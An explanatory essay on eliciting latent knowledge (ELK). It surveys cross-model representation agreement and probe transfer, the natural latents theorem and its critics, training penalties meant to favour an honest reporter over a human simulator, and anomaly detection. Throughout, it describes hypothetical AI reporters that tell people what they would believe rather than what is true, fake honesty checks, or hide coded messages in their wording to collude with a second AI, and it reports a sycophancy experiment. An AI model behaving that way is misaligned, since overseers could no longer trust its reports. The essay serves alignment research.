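Models trained with different random seeds may agree because they share the same data, architecture and objective. A better test changes one or more of these while keeping the world being modelled the same. If the models then stop agreeing, their earlier agreement depended at least partly on arbitrary training choices. Agreement that persists through all these changes is better evidence that any good model needs the representation.

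Existing evidence covers each change only in part:

- **Data.** Huh and colleagues describe an early experiment with two vision networks, one trained on objects and the other on places. Researchers connected the first part of one network to the last part of the other through a simple learned layer, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.
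- **Architecture.** *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four language models. Three that read text from left to right had higher CKA with each other than with a fourth that reads in both directions. Architecture predicted similarity better than the developer or the data source did. Nearest neighbours did not separate the two groups.
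- **Objective.** Shi and colleagues prove, for a small idealized model, that two different training objectives can produce the same order of distances but different distances. This doesn't explain the gap between real vision and language models, whose distances differ by much more than a change that preserves their order.

Even agreement across all these changes might reflect what people choose to write and photograph. In the four-model comparison, three models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different. This suggests the models partly share statistics about which words occur together. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet know all the settings in which representations converge, or how far they converge.

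In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) give a more specific account of what models share. They treat an activation as a sum of directions for an object's few relevant attributes, plus noise. An object has the same relevant attributes in every model, but their directions and strengths vary between models. Two models can therefore both place a lemon close to a lime, because the fruits share many attributes, even if the exact distances differ. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation in terms of a few directions. The rewritten activations often matched better across models than the originals did.

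The models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. If the same is true of events, models may agree least about the unusual kinds of tampering that matter most for eliciting latent knowledge.

Agreement between models also doesn't determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't show whether it represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Finding the same state in a second brain or model wouldn't resolve the puzzle.

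### What agreement lets people carry over

Different degrees of agreement allow people to reuse different things:

| What two models share | What people can reuse |
|---|---|
| Variables, up to order and scale | Names for individual variables, once matched |
| Activations, up to a rotation | Linear probes, steering vectors and labels based on nearest neighbours |
| Activations, up to any invertible linear map | Probes and steering vectors, each with its own conversion rule |
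| Nearest neighbours only | Labels for inputs close to labelled ones |
| Broad categories only | Labels for those categories, but not for finer distinctions |

In the middle three rows, the agreement has to hold on the inputs where people want to use the reader. Yao and colleagues warn that agreement up to a linear map can be nearly trivial on a small sample. If two models have 4,000 dimensions and we compare them on 1,000 inputs, some linear map will usually match their activations exactly, even if the models are unrelated, so the map has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

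Several experiments have tested this by moving probes between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model and linearly converted for a 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tried larger models from three families. They used unlabeled neutral text to fit a linear map from the new model's activations to those of the model the probe was trained on. They then converted each probe with the rule given earlier, replacing the inverse with this map. The converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the new model. Steering vectors, which need a map in the other direction, usually kept less of their effect.

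Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested 30 ordered pairs of models from four families. They aligned the representations in each pair with a rotation fitted to 600 unlabelled sentences, then tested probes trained on one model on the other. On tasks such as recognizing unsafe requests, the transferred probes kept 94–99.5% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. On a test of truthfulness, they kept 86% of the performance of the second model's own probes of the same kind, and 74% of the performance of a stronger kind.

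Probes for a model's own behaviour transferred less well. One kind predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, and its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.82 to 0.62 after transfer. This is partly because the models give in on different questions, so even a perfect probe for one would make mistakes on another. Usama and Chang transferred probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. These were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

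Alpman and Altun's more flexible maps reproduced the new model's activations more accurately than the rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but the probes worked worse. The flexible maps shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the ones the probes needed. Fitting the rotation on sentences from four domains improved transfer to an unfamiliar set of malicious prompts by 0.10 AUROC. This is consistent with the earlier argument for including strange scenes when fitting a map between two predictors, even if nobody can label the scenes.

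Transferring a probe saves only a modest number of labels where people can provide them. Alpman and Altun estimate that a transferred probe was as good as a new one trained on at most 4 labelled examples for unsafe requests, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for the difficulty of maths problems. Transfer could be more valuable for questions that people can no longer answer, provided that the original probe was honest. If the original probe tracks what the screen shows, an accurately transferred probe will too, and their agreement will not be independent evidence about the diamond.

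## If a concept is natural, is its translation guaranteed?

A theorem guarantees that a natural concept has a translation, but not that anyone can find it. The theorem also assumes that we and the AI make the same predictions about the relevant observations, which is least likely when the AI knows something we don't.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In this hypothesis, an abstraction is a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. For example, a gear's speed affects the machine around it, but the exact motion of one of its atoms does not. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones.

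Some of these claims could be true and others false. The world might have good summaries that AI systems don't learn, or AI systems might learn good summaries that people don't use.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a narrower result about what follows if a concept has two particular properties. As motivation, the paper notes that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it.

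### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the world that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.

- A latent variable **mediates** between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value. Everything the two observations share has to go through it.
- A latent variable is **redundant** if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone determines it too.

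A natural latent has both properties. For a small exact example, let B, N₁ and N₂ be the results of three fair coin tosses, and let X₁ = (B, N₁) and X₂ = (B, N₂). The observations X₁ and X₂ share the bit B, and each has its own noise.

| Latent variable | Does it mediate? | Does each observation determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes |
| B and N₁ together | Yes | No, X₂ has no information about N₁ |
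| B xor N₁ | No, B still links the observations | No |
| A constant | No | Yes, trivially |

Only B is natural here, apart from relabelled versions such as 1 − B.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Let M be any mediator and R any redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix a value of M, and let p be the probability that R = 0 given that value.

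1. Given M, the two observations are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. The chance that the first is 0 and the second is something else is therefore p(1 − p).
3. The two are always equal, so this chance must be zero, and p must be 0 or 1.

The same argument works for every other value of R, so M determines R. In the coin example, Bob can compute B from whatever mediator he uses.

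A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observations, each can compute the other's.

### Why only natural latents have the guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent variable is a mediator, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. The argument above shows that it is enough for her variable to be a natural latent. This is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ is a mediator because, once we know its value, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

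If Alice uses B and N₁ together, for instance, Bob's choice of X₂ defeats her, because nothing in X₂ depends on N₁.

Only Alice's variable has to be natural. In ELK, Alice is the human and Bob is the AI, so the AI's variables can be as messy as Christiano and colleagues feared, as long as they explain everything the two observations have in common.

A coin's unknown bias is a sensible variable that can fail the test. Two flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias mediates between them. But one flip gives little information about the bias, so another agent could explain the two flips without any variable that determines the bias.

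### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure the errors in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know M. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about R that remains after seeing just one of the observations. Then

uncertainty about R given M ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

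In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let R be whether most of the flips in the first batch were heads. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about R, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits.

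R is not natural. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both give a majority of heads, so the batches share more information than R contains. The bias is a better candidate because each observation is now a batch instead of a single flip. But no batch determines the bias exactly, so we have to round it. Coarse rounding leaves the batches dependent on each other even when we know the rounded bias, while fine rounding makes the rounded bias harder to work out from one batch.

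Some latents remain partly random even given all the observations. Lorell (2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that an earlier proof about redrawing such latents at random was wrong. The replacement proof uses a different measure of error. The main theorem does not depend on either proof.

### Where natural latents come from

An exact natural latent exists only if the observations share some value and are otherwise independent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being an exact natural latent. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chaotic motion makes the details of distant chunks nearly independent.

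Natural latents can also connect different times. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one part of the state stays the same while the rest gets scrambled. After an hour in an undisturbed vault, the air molecules retain no trace of where they started, but the diamond is still there. The state of the vault at either time is enough to tell whether it contains a diamond, so the diamond's presence is a good candidate for a natural latent between the two times.

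Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why trained systems might use such variables. Limited capacity favors storing the smallest variable that connects a system's observations, and missing or unreliable inputs favor tracking information that many inputs reveal. These pressures are plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular training method responds to them.

### What the theorem guarantees in the SmartVault

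Let X₁ be the camera footage and actions so far, and let X₂ be the footage to come. Suppose the predictor's internal state keeps everything in X₁ that helps forecast X₂. The state is then a mediator, so it determines anything that X₁ and X₂ each determine on their own. An example is what the screen shows, if that stays the same from one moment to the next.

After a hidden theft, however, the future footage does not reveal whether the diamond is there. The past actions might, but redundancy requires both observations to reveal it. With this choice of observations, the theorem guarantees a translation for "the screen shows a diamond", which is the human simulator's concept, but not for "the diamond is in the vault".

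We could instead choose the physical state of the vault at two different times. The diamond's presence is then much closer to natural, but the theorem also requires the person and the AI to make the same predictions about those states. Suppose the AI has worked out that a sequence of actions will swap the diamond for a fake. The person expects an inspection to find a diamond and the AI expects a fake, so the theorem doesn't apply. ELK matters most in cases like this one, where the AI predicts better than we do.

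On a more favourable reading, the human and the AI only need to agree before the AI takes the particular actions into account. They might share general expectations about how diamonds behave, and a translation based on these could still work after the AI has updated its beliefs. That seems reasonable for familiar kinds of theft. It is less reassuring if the AI also has a better general theory of what can happen to a diamond, because the two then disagree from the start.

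*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024) argues that nearly equal predictions do not always guarantee a translation either. Suppose one model describes the three coins as above, and another adds a one-in-a-million chance that both observations also contain the same random file of ten million bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first model to the second, a standard measure of how much their predictions differ, is only about 0.0000014 bits. Yet the second model's natural latent has to include the file whenever it appears, which adds about ten bits on average.

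The approximate theorem has a related weakness, because its errors are averages over all scenes. Suppose half of all scenes contain a diamond, and the screen is wrong in one scene in 10,000. Seeing the screen then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is present. By this measure, a reporter that reads the screen is an excellent translation, even though it is wrong about every hidden theft.

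### A function that nobody can compute

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem determines only what information the AI's variables contain. If Bob stores B xor N₁ in one place and N₁ in another, the two together mediate, so B can be computed from them. But a linear probe can't read B from them, just as it couldn't read D from D xor S and S in the vault example.

Critics give a more extreme example, similar to the encrypted copy of the diamond's position. A one-way permutation is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and applying one changes none of the quantities in the theorem. They argue that the hope of easy translation depends on concepts being recognisably the same in different minds, which information theory alone can't express. Supporters agree that the theory needs an account of encodings.

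Wentworth and Lorell similarly concede that although people can communicate using words for natural latents, they still have to work out which word refers to which latent over which parts of the world.

### Who divides up the observations?

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observations. The critics give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If we describe the particles by their two positions, we can tell which side they are on from either number, so the side is redundant. If we describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, we can tell the side only from the first number, so it is no longer redundant.

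Defenders reply that physics favours some divisions over others. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes sense to divide the world into small regions of space and time rather than into variables that mix the states of several distant regions. Agents don't usually sense such mixtures either. Any invertible change of description within a region is harmless, because it affects neither mediation nor redundancy.

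The critics answer that physicists reasonably describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it. They also doubt that harmless local changes stay harmless when combined, since many small overlapping changes can add up to one that mixes distant regions.

The defenders' reply seems fairly strong for a diamond, which occupies one small region of space. It helps less with concepts such as ownership, where the evidence is spread across contracts, memories and habits.

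### Concepts that only some things share

A single natural latent also can't represent subgroups. Suppose three observations all share the bit B, and the first two also share another bit, C. Given B alone, the first two observations are still correlated through C. If we add C to the latent, the third observation no longer determines the latent. So the three observations have no natural latent, although their structure is simple. The same problem arises with people, since children resemble one another in ways that people in general do not.

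*Condensation* discusses a theory by Sam Eisenstat that has similar goals to the work on natural latents. The theory allows a separate latent variable for every group of observations. To score a model on a set of observations, we add up the information in all the latents that contribute to any observation in the set, and compare the total with the information in the observations.

In the example, all three observations share B, the first two also share C, and each observation has its own noise bit. The latents behind the first two observations are B, C and two noise bits. That is four bits, exactly as many as those observations contain, so this set gets a perfect score, as does every other set of observations. If two models both score perfectly, then for each group of observations, one model's latents for that group and all larger groups containing it are a function of the other model's corresponding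 latents.

This handles a hierarchy of concepts much better and includes natural latents as a special case. But the result is still about the information in the latents, and it starts from a given set of observations.

### Do natural abstractions depend on the observer?

Another objection is that minds share concepts only because the minds are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so "top half" is a useful concept. Another scores points for making the central square black and the rim white, and has no use for "top half". A player with enough memory could use a separate rule for every pixel and do without either concept. The post argues that convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which leaves little of the original hypothesis.

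In a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth agreed that agents need mostly the same environment, but argued that capable agents can make up for different senses, as people did when they built instruments to detect infrared light and radio waves. He thought different goals should not matter either, provided that they reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire those abilities. If such agents failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis. He also expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set, with weaker agents using different subsets of it.

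The pixel game seems to be a weak counterexample to the theorem. If its starting pixels are independent, they share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. But the game does show that an agent may need concepts that aren't natural, which matters if people's values contain such concepts.

In a similar exchange about a gas, a critic objects that pressure seems natural, but someone might care only about where one particular particle will be. Defenders reply that, because of chaos, ordinary measurements predict the particle's later position no better than pressure, temperature and volume do. The critic answers that this depends on how precisely the observer can measure. Both sides can accept that what counts as natural depends on what an agent can observe, and still expect agents to become more alike as they build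 better instruments.

Other critics doubt that even physics supplies one set of concepts for everyone. Temperature applies both to a gas of molecules and to a gas of photons, although no single microscopic property corresponds to it in both. Physicists also use different theories at different scales, and these theories do not always fit together where those scales meet. On this view, today's networks form similar representations mainly because their training data comes from human cameras and writing. More varied data would extend the similarity, but that data would still come through human instruments.

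This is a good reason not to treat similar networks as proof of an objective set of concepts. It is less of a problem for ELK, because there we want to find human concepts and the AI learns largely from human data. The problem would grow if future systems learned mostly from their own experiments, at scales where people have few concepts.

### Convergence without naturalness

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, from May 2026, makes a more modest claim. It compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but look alike because both animals need to swim fast. Squid face some of the same demands but lack a backbone, so they developed a very different shape. Similarly, minds may share a concept because they learned under similar pressures, and may lose it when their design or training changes.

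An ordinary image classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make it label an apple as a toaster. Researchers trained other classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Changes that fooled these classifiers made more sense to people. For example, the change that switched the label from "cloud" to "mountain" added a dark outline and made the white areas look like snow. So whether a classifier learned the human-like concept depended on its design, and ordinary photographs did not reveal the difference.

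The SmartVault applies this sort of pressure because it searches for actions whose predicted videos get high ratings. If the AI's concept of a safe diamond differs slightly from ours, the search is likely to find cases where the difference matters. Agreement on ordinary scenes is therefore less reassuring than it would be without such a search.

### Looking for shared computation

Another approach compares whole world models, without dividing the observations in advance. It adapts the *algorithmic Markov condition*, which describes how strings of data depend on one another in terms of the shortest programs that produce them together.

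Suppose two models take in observations of a strawberry and produce predictions. We look for the shortest description of both models together as networks of smaller programs. If that description uses one shared program to work out facts about the strawberry and passes the results to a separate final step for each model, the shared program is a candidate for the models' common concept of a strawberry. The models can still make different predictions, because their final steps can differ.

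This approach accounts for computation as well as information, which addresses one of the main gaps in the theorem. However, no general method can find the shortest program for an arbitrary task. The approach also describes only the models' input-output behavior. A real network might compute the same outputs less directly, so the shared program might not correspond to anything in its activations. It is also unclear what should count as the same concept when a theory changes, as when people learned that water is H₂O and began to make different predictions about it.

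### Are "diamond", "tampering" and "harm" natural?

A concept can fail the test for naturalness and still be translatable. If three objects are lying on the floor, we can't tell from any one of them that there are three, but we can count them once we can detect each one. In general, if a concept is a function of several natural latents and each of them has a translation, then the concept has one too, though people still have to specify the function.

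"Diamond", as a material, is a good candidate for a natural latent. The same crystal structure runs through the whole stone, so any chip reveals it, and once we know the structure, small defects in one part give little information about those in another. Glass can look similar but has a different structure. However, the owner may care about one particular stone, and an atom-for-atom copy would differ from it only in its history, which may have left few traces.

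"A diamond on the screen" is also a good candidate for a natural concept, since many patches of the image reveal it and it persists from frame to frame. A list of such concepts would therefore include both the diamond and its picture. The list could greatly reduce the number of labels people need, but both would still fit every label from ordinary scenes.

"Tampering" is harder. One kind of tampering may be natural, such as a looped video that repeats the same flicker every few minutes. But the general category also includes cutting a cable, swapping the stone and bribing a guard. These all interfere with what the owners intended, which can't be learned by examining the cable or the stone. A careful thief also tries to remove every trace that people might notice, which destroys the redundancy that would have made the theft easy to recognise.

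"Harm" depends even more on information from outside the scene. A wound may be natural, because many parts of the injured tissue reveal it. But whether a surgeon's cut harmed the patient depends on what would have happened without the operation and on what the patient wanted. Social animals like us might still converge on similar ideas of harm, and a model trained on human writing could learn ours well. The theorem can't settle whether the model's concept would still match ours in situations that no one has written about.

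## When would training favour an honest reporter?

Training would favour an honest reporter if honesty cost less, by whatever measure the training uses, than working out what a person would believe. The direct translator and the human simulator match the labels equally well, so Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to break the tie:

training loss = label error + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If neither reporter makes label errors, training favours the one with the lower penalty. For each penalty they propose, the researchers look for a possible predictor, however unusual, that would give the simulator the lower penalty. Such a counterexample shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to favour the honest reporter, but it might still do so for the predictors people actually build.

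### What each reporter needs from the predictor

The simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, so it still works if retraining scrambles the predictor's internal variables but leaves the video format unchanged. The translator depends on where the predictor stores each fact and in what form. For example, it might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, in which case renumbering the variables would make its answers meaningless. A larger or stranger predictor can therefore make translation harder, while simulation stays about as hard as before.

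Some existing tools for reading activations may work rather like simulators. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods that use one language model to put another's activations into words. The test questions were about facts such as a country's currency. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained to read the original's activations averaged 64%, as did an ordinary copy given only the input text. With Ministral 8B, the trained reader averaged 61% and the text-only copy 68%.

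Li and colleagues also reconstructed the input text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which worked about as well as the trained reader in most categories. When the reader had learned facts that the other model hadn't, it tended to make up answers from its own knowledge. The similar scores show that such a test can't detect whether the readers ignored the other model's knowledge, but they don't prove that the readers did.

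### Penalising length, running time and late reading

A penalty on the reporter's length seems to favour the translator, particularly if people train a separate reporter for each question. The translator has to define each human concept in the predictor's variables, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, including how the concepts relate to one another, even if it answers only one question.

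The counterexample is a predictor so large that even one definition is longer than the human model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The predictor tracks every cell, so the translator must store the exact pattern of cells in each object. Doubling the number of cells in an object doubles that part of the translator. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so with large enough objects the simulator is shorter.

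**Running time.** Penalising slow reporters might favour the translator, which can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while the simulator has to work out from the video what a person would conclude. But if the training scenes make that easy, the simulator's running time is fixed, while a translator for a predictor with ten trillion variables may have to consult many of them and so take longer. Harder scenes would slow the simulator, but this helps only up to a point, because both reporters could fail on a question that depends on breaking a code. The researchers found this counterexample less decisive than the one about length, and left open whether choosing the right scenes could give the translator a large enough advantage.

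Training could favour the translator if it penalised a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. A predictor usually computes whether a theft will happen before it computes the final video, so the translator can answer at that earlier point. The simulator has to wait for the end of the video, because a fake screen might tear and reveal the theft.

In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera so well that no clue will appear, and only later takes the diamond. After the tampering, the predictor can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. Suppose a reporter stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It finishes earlier than the translator and misses the theft.

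### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

The translator's dependence on the encoding can also give it an advantage if training penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A reporter works with a predictor if its answers would look plausible to a person, and the penalty is the logarithm of the number of such predictors. The translator receives a smaller penalty because it works only with predictors that store the relevant facts in the right places, while the simulator works with any predictor that outputs video in the right format.

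To see why a logarithm makes sense, suppose it takes P bits to specify a predictor, so there are 2ᴾ possible predictors. If a reporter of length R works with 2ᴾ⁻ᵏ of them, knowing the reporter saves k bits when we specify the predictor. The reporter's length plus the penalty is then

R + log₂(number of predictors) = R + P − k

which is the length of a joint description of the reporter and the predictor. The translator's definitions do double duty, because they also describe part of the predictor.

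Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the translator 1,500,000 and the predictor 10,000,000. Knowing the translator shortens the predictor's description by 1,200,000 bits, and knowing the simulator saves nothing. The total is then 10,300,000 bits with the translator and 11,000,000 with the simulator, so a preference for the smaller total favours the translator even though it is longer than the simulator.

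A bad reporter can fake this dependence on the encoding. It stores a copy of the intended predictor, spot-checks the real one against the copy, and gives nonsensical answers if they differ. Otherwise it simulates a human. It works with only one predictor, so its penalty is log₂(1) = 0. Storing the copy takes 10,000,000 bits, which brings the total back to 11,000,000, so training still favours the translator. But if training combines the penalty with one for running time instead of length, the copy adds almost nothing to the total, and training can favour the bad reporter.

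The simulator also wins if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor that simulates atoms could have an enormous number of variables that all follow the same few laws. If it takes only 100,000 bits to specify, the translator can't save more than 100,000 bits. Its total is then at least 1,500,000 bits, compared with 1,100,000 for the simulator. (A good predictor would also have to specify which arrangements of atoms are likely, including the ones that make up people, so it may never be this simple.)

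A reporter can depend on the predictor's encoding without being honest. One that copies the predictor's internal variable for what the screen shows depends on the encoding as much as one that copies the variable for the diamond. Retraining the predictor and checking whether the reporter still works won't always expose a simulator, because an honest translator will also keep working if the training runs produce the same encoding. Deliberately scrambling the predictor's variables would be a better test.

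### Rewarding varied or consistent answers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. Several started from two scenes that look identical on video, although the diamond is stolen in only one of them. The simulator gives the same answers about both, so training could reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a *random seed* (an arbitrary number that determines the outcome of a random choice) without translating any of it. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the seed to pick one. If a person would think a theft was 30% likely, the reporter announces a theft in about 30% of such scenes, whether or not one happened.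 The labels don't reveal this, because people label only scenes they are sure about, and in those scenes nearly every situation the reporter could pick gives the same answer.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. Even answers that seem random could help if the two AIs shared a code. The reporter could hide messages in its choice of words, or in invented details about things people can't easily check, such as the far side of the Moon. Restricting the wording and checking the answers for consistency makes this harder. But in scenes where a person can't rule out tampering, the reporter can still invent an answer about whether it happened and use that answer in its code.

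Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns across many scenes. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one place in the computer's memory, which in fact helps to corrupt the camera. Under those plans, the predictor expects tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time. A person who notices the memory accesses but doesn't understand them expects each 1% of the time. Across these scenes, the two reporters give the following answers:

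| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

The diamond looks safe in about half of these scenes, and the simulator attributes them evenly to tampering and defence. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of scenes. It reports both in only 0.5%, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. A training process could penalise this unexplained negative correlation.

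A bad reporter could learn to add a correlation in the opposite direction. It would have to know which of people's expectations are wrong, but it may not need to run the whole predictor to find out. A model twice as large as the human model might be enough, and would take comparatively little computation if the predictor were a trillion times as large. The researchers call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

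### How the kind of encoding changes the cost

The number of bits needed to specify a translator also depends on whether its definitions carry over to the next predictor. The table continues the invented example, in which the reporter must define 1,000 human concepts. It gives the lengths in bits of a new translator, of the changes needed to adapt an honest translator from the previous model, and of the simulator.

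| Encoding | New translator | Adapting the last translator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different in every run | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Repeatable but arbitrary | 1,500,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Natural, with short definitions | 200,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the encoding is different in every run, each model needs a new translator, and a penalty on length favours the simulator every time. It would favour the translator if the translator's definitions averaged fewer than 1,000 bits instead of 1,500, or if the questions involved only 20 concepts, which would take 30,000 bits to define. People could also fit a map between the two models' activations without using any labels. The map might be far longer than either reporter, but if people fit it separately, its length doesn't count against the translator.

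Li and colleagues found that a different encoding can make it much harder for one model to read another's activations. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy across the six categories was between 0% and 20%, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama read its own. These models come from different families, so activations from a different training run of the same model would probably be easier to read.

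If the encoding is **repeatable but arbitrary**, the first translator is no shorter, and a penalty on length alone would still select the simulator. The simulator is also reusable, because the video format doesn't change. The honest translator's advantage is that it can be learned once, on a model and in scenes where people can check the answers, and then adapted to the next model. Adapting it takes 50,000 bits, while replacing it with a simulator takes 1,000,000. Training should then penalise how much the reporter changes from the previous one, instead of its total length.

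The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for a similar proposal, which trains a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor is meant to be simple enough that honest translation is the easiest option. The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second, quite different method. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might first calculate every cell and later also track gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. Even if the new method contributes only 1% of the prediction at first, an honest reporter needs a new set of definitions for it. It may be easier to add a simulator of a human for that part. The reporter would then be honest about knowledge stored in the old way and simulate a human for the rest. Reusing an honest reporter therefore works only if stronger models keep the old encoding and also store their new knowledge in it.

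If the concepts are natural, the translator may be short enough for training to favour it over the simulator without help from an earlier model, although the natural latent theorem doesn't guarantee a short translation. Training could also favour a short translator even if some labels are wrong. Recording one exception among a million labels takes about 20 bits, so a translator 800,000 bits shorter than the simulator could disagree with up to 40,000 wrong labels before losing its advantage.

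But the diamond's image on the screen may be just as natural a concept as the diamond itself. A reporter that reads the image could then be as short as the honest translator, and both would be shorter than the full simulator.

### Labels that never separate the reporters

In all three cases, if the labels never distinguish the honest reporter from a rival, which one training favours depends entirely on the penalty or on the biases of the training process. Labels from scenes where the two disagree can help, but a modified version of the rival may fit those labels too.

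Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks only three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label counts against a reporter that imitates this observer, but not against one that imitates a more careful observer who checks all hundred. The second reporter still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

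The researchers would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as unsafe if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator shouldn't report a theft that people couldn't detect, so even one alarm would deserve attention. The method would stop working if training rewarded reporters for disagreeing or raising alarms. Reporters that used the predictor's state as a random seed would also cause many false alarms.

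*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to extrapolate from weaker evaluators to a better one. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, and when people use the model, the prompt describes a stricter one. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility". Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test prompts described an evaluator with s = 0.

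The model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. It learned to use the description properly in only six of the nine training runs. The experiment is also easier than ELK because the researchers knew the right answers, and the training signal separated honesty from flattery whenever s was below 1, since correcting the user then already earned more than agreeing.

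The Alignment Research Center had considered similar proposals and had doubts about how far they would extend. A model could learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than any in its training, and that evaluator would still miss some kinds of tampering. If each label identifies the evaluator who produced it, the model may learn to predict what each one would say. Its behaviour could then be unreliable when someone asks for the judgement of an evaluator that the training process could never have produced.

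### Asking why the diamond appears

The Alignment Research Center's next approach avoids labelled thefts. As the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains, it has three steps:

1. Collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it predicts that the diamond will keep appearing.
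3. In a new scene, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction.

Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief replaces it with a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason. Even a perfect atom-for-atom copy should count as an anomaly, because the original arrangement didn't persist.

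This approach doesn't require anyone to translate the word "diamond", and it can start from whatever encoding the predictor uses. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the same idea to locate gliders in a model by looking for the reason its outputs are correlated. For example, two distant sensors might usually fire 200 steps apart because one glider passes both. If two separate gliders happen to arrive at the right times, the sensors show the same pattern for a different reason.

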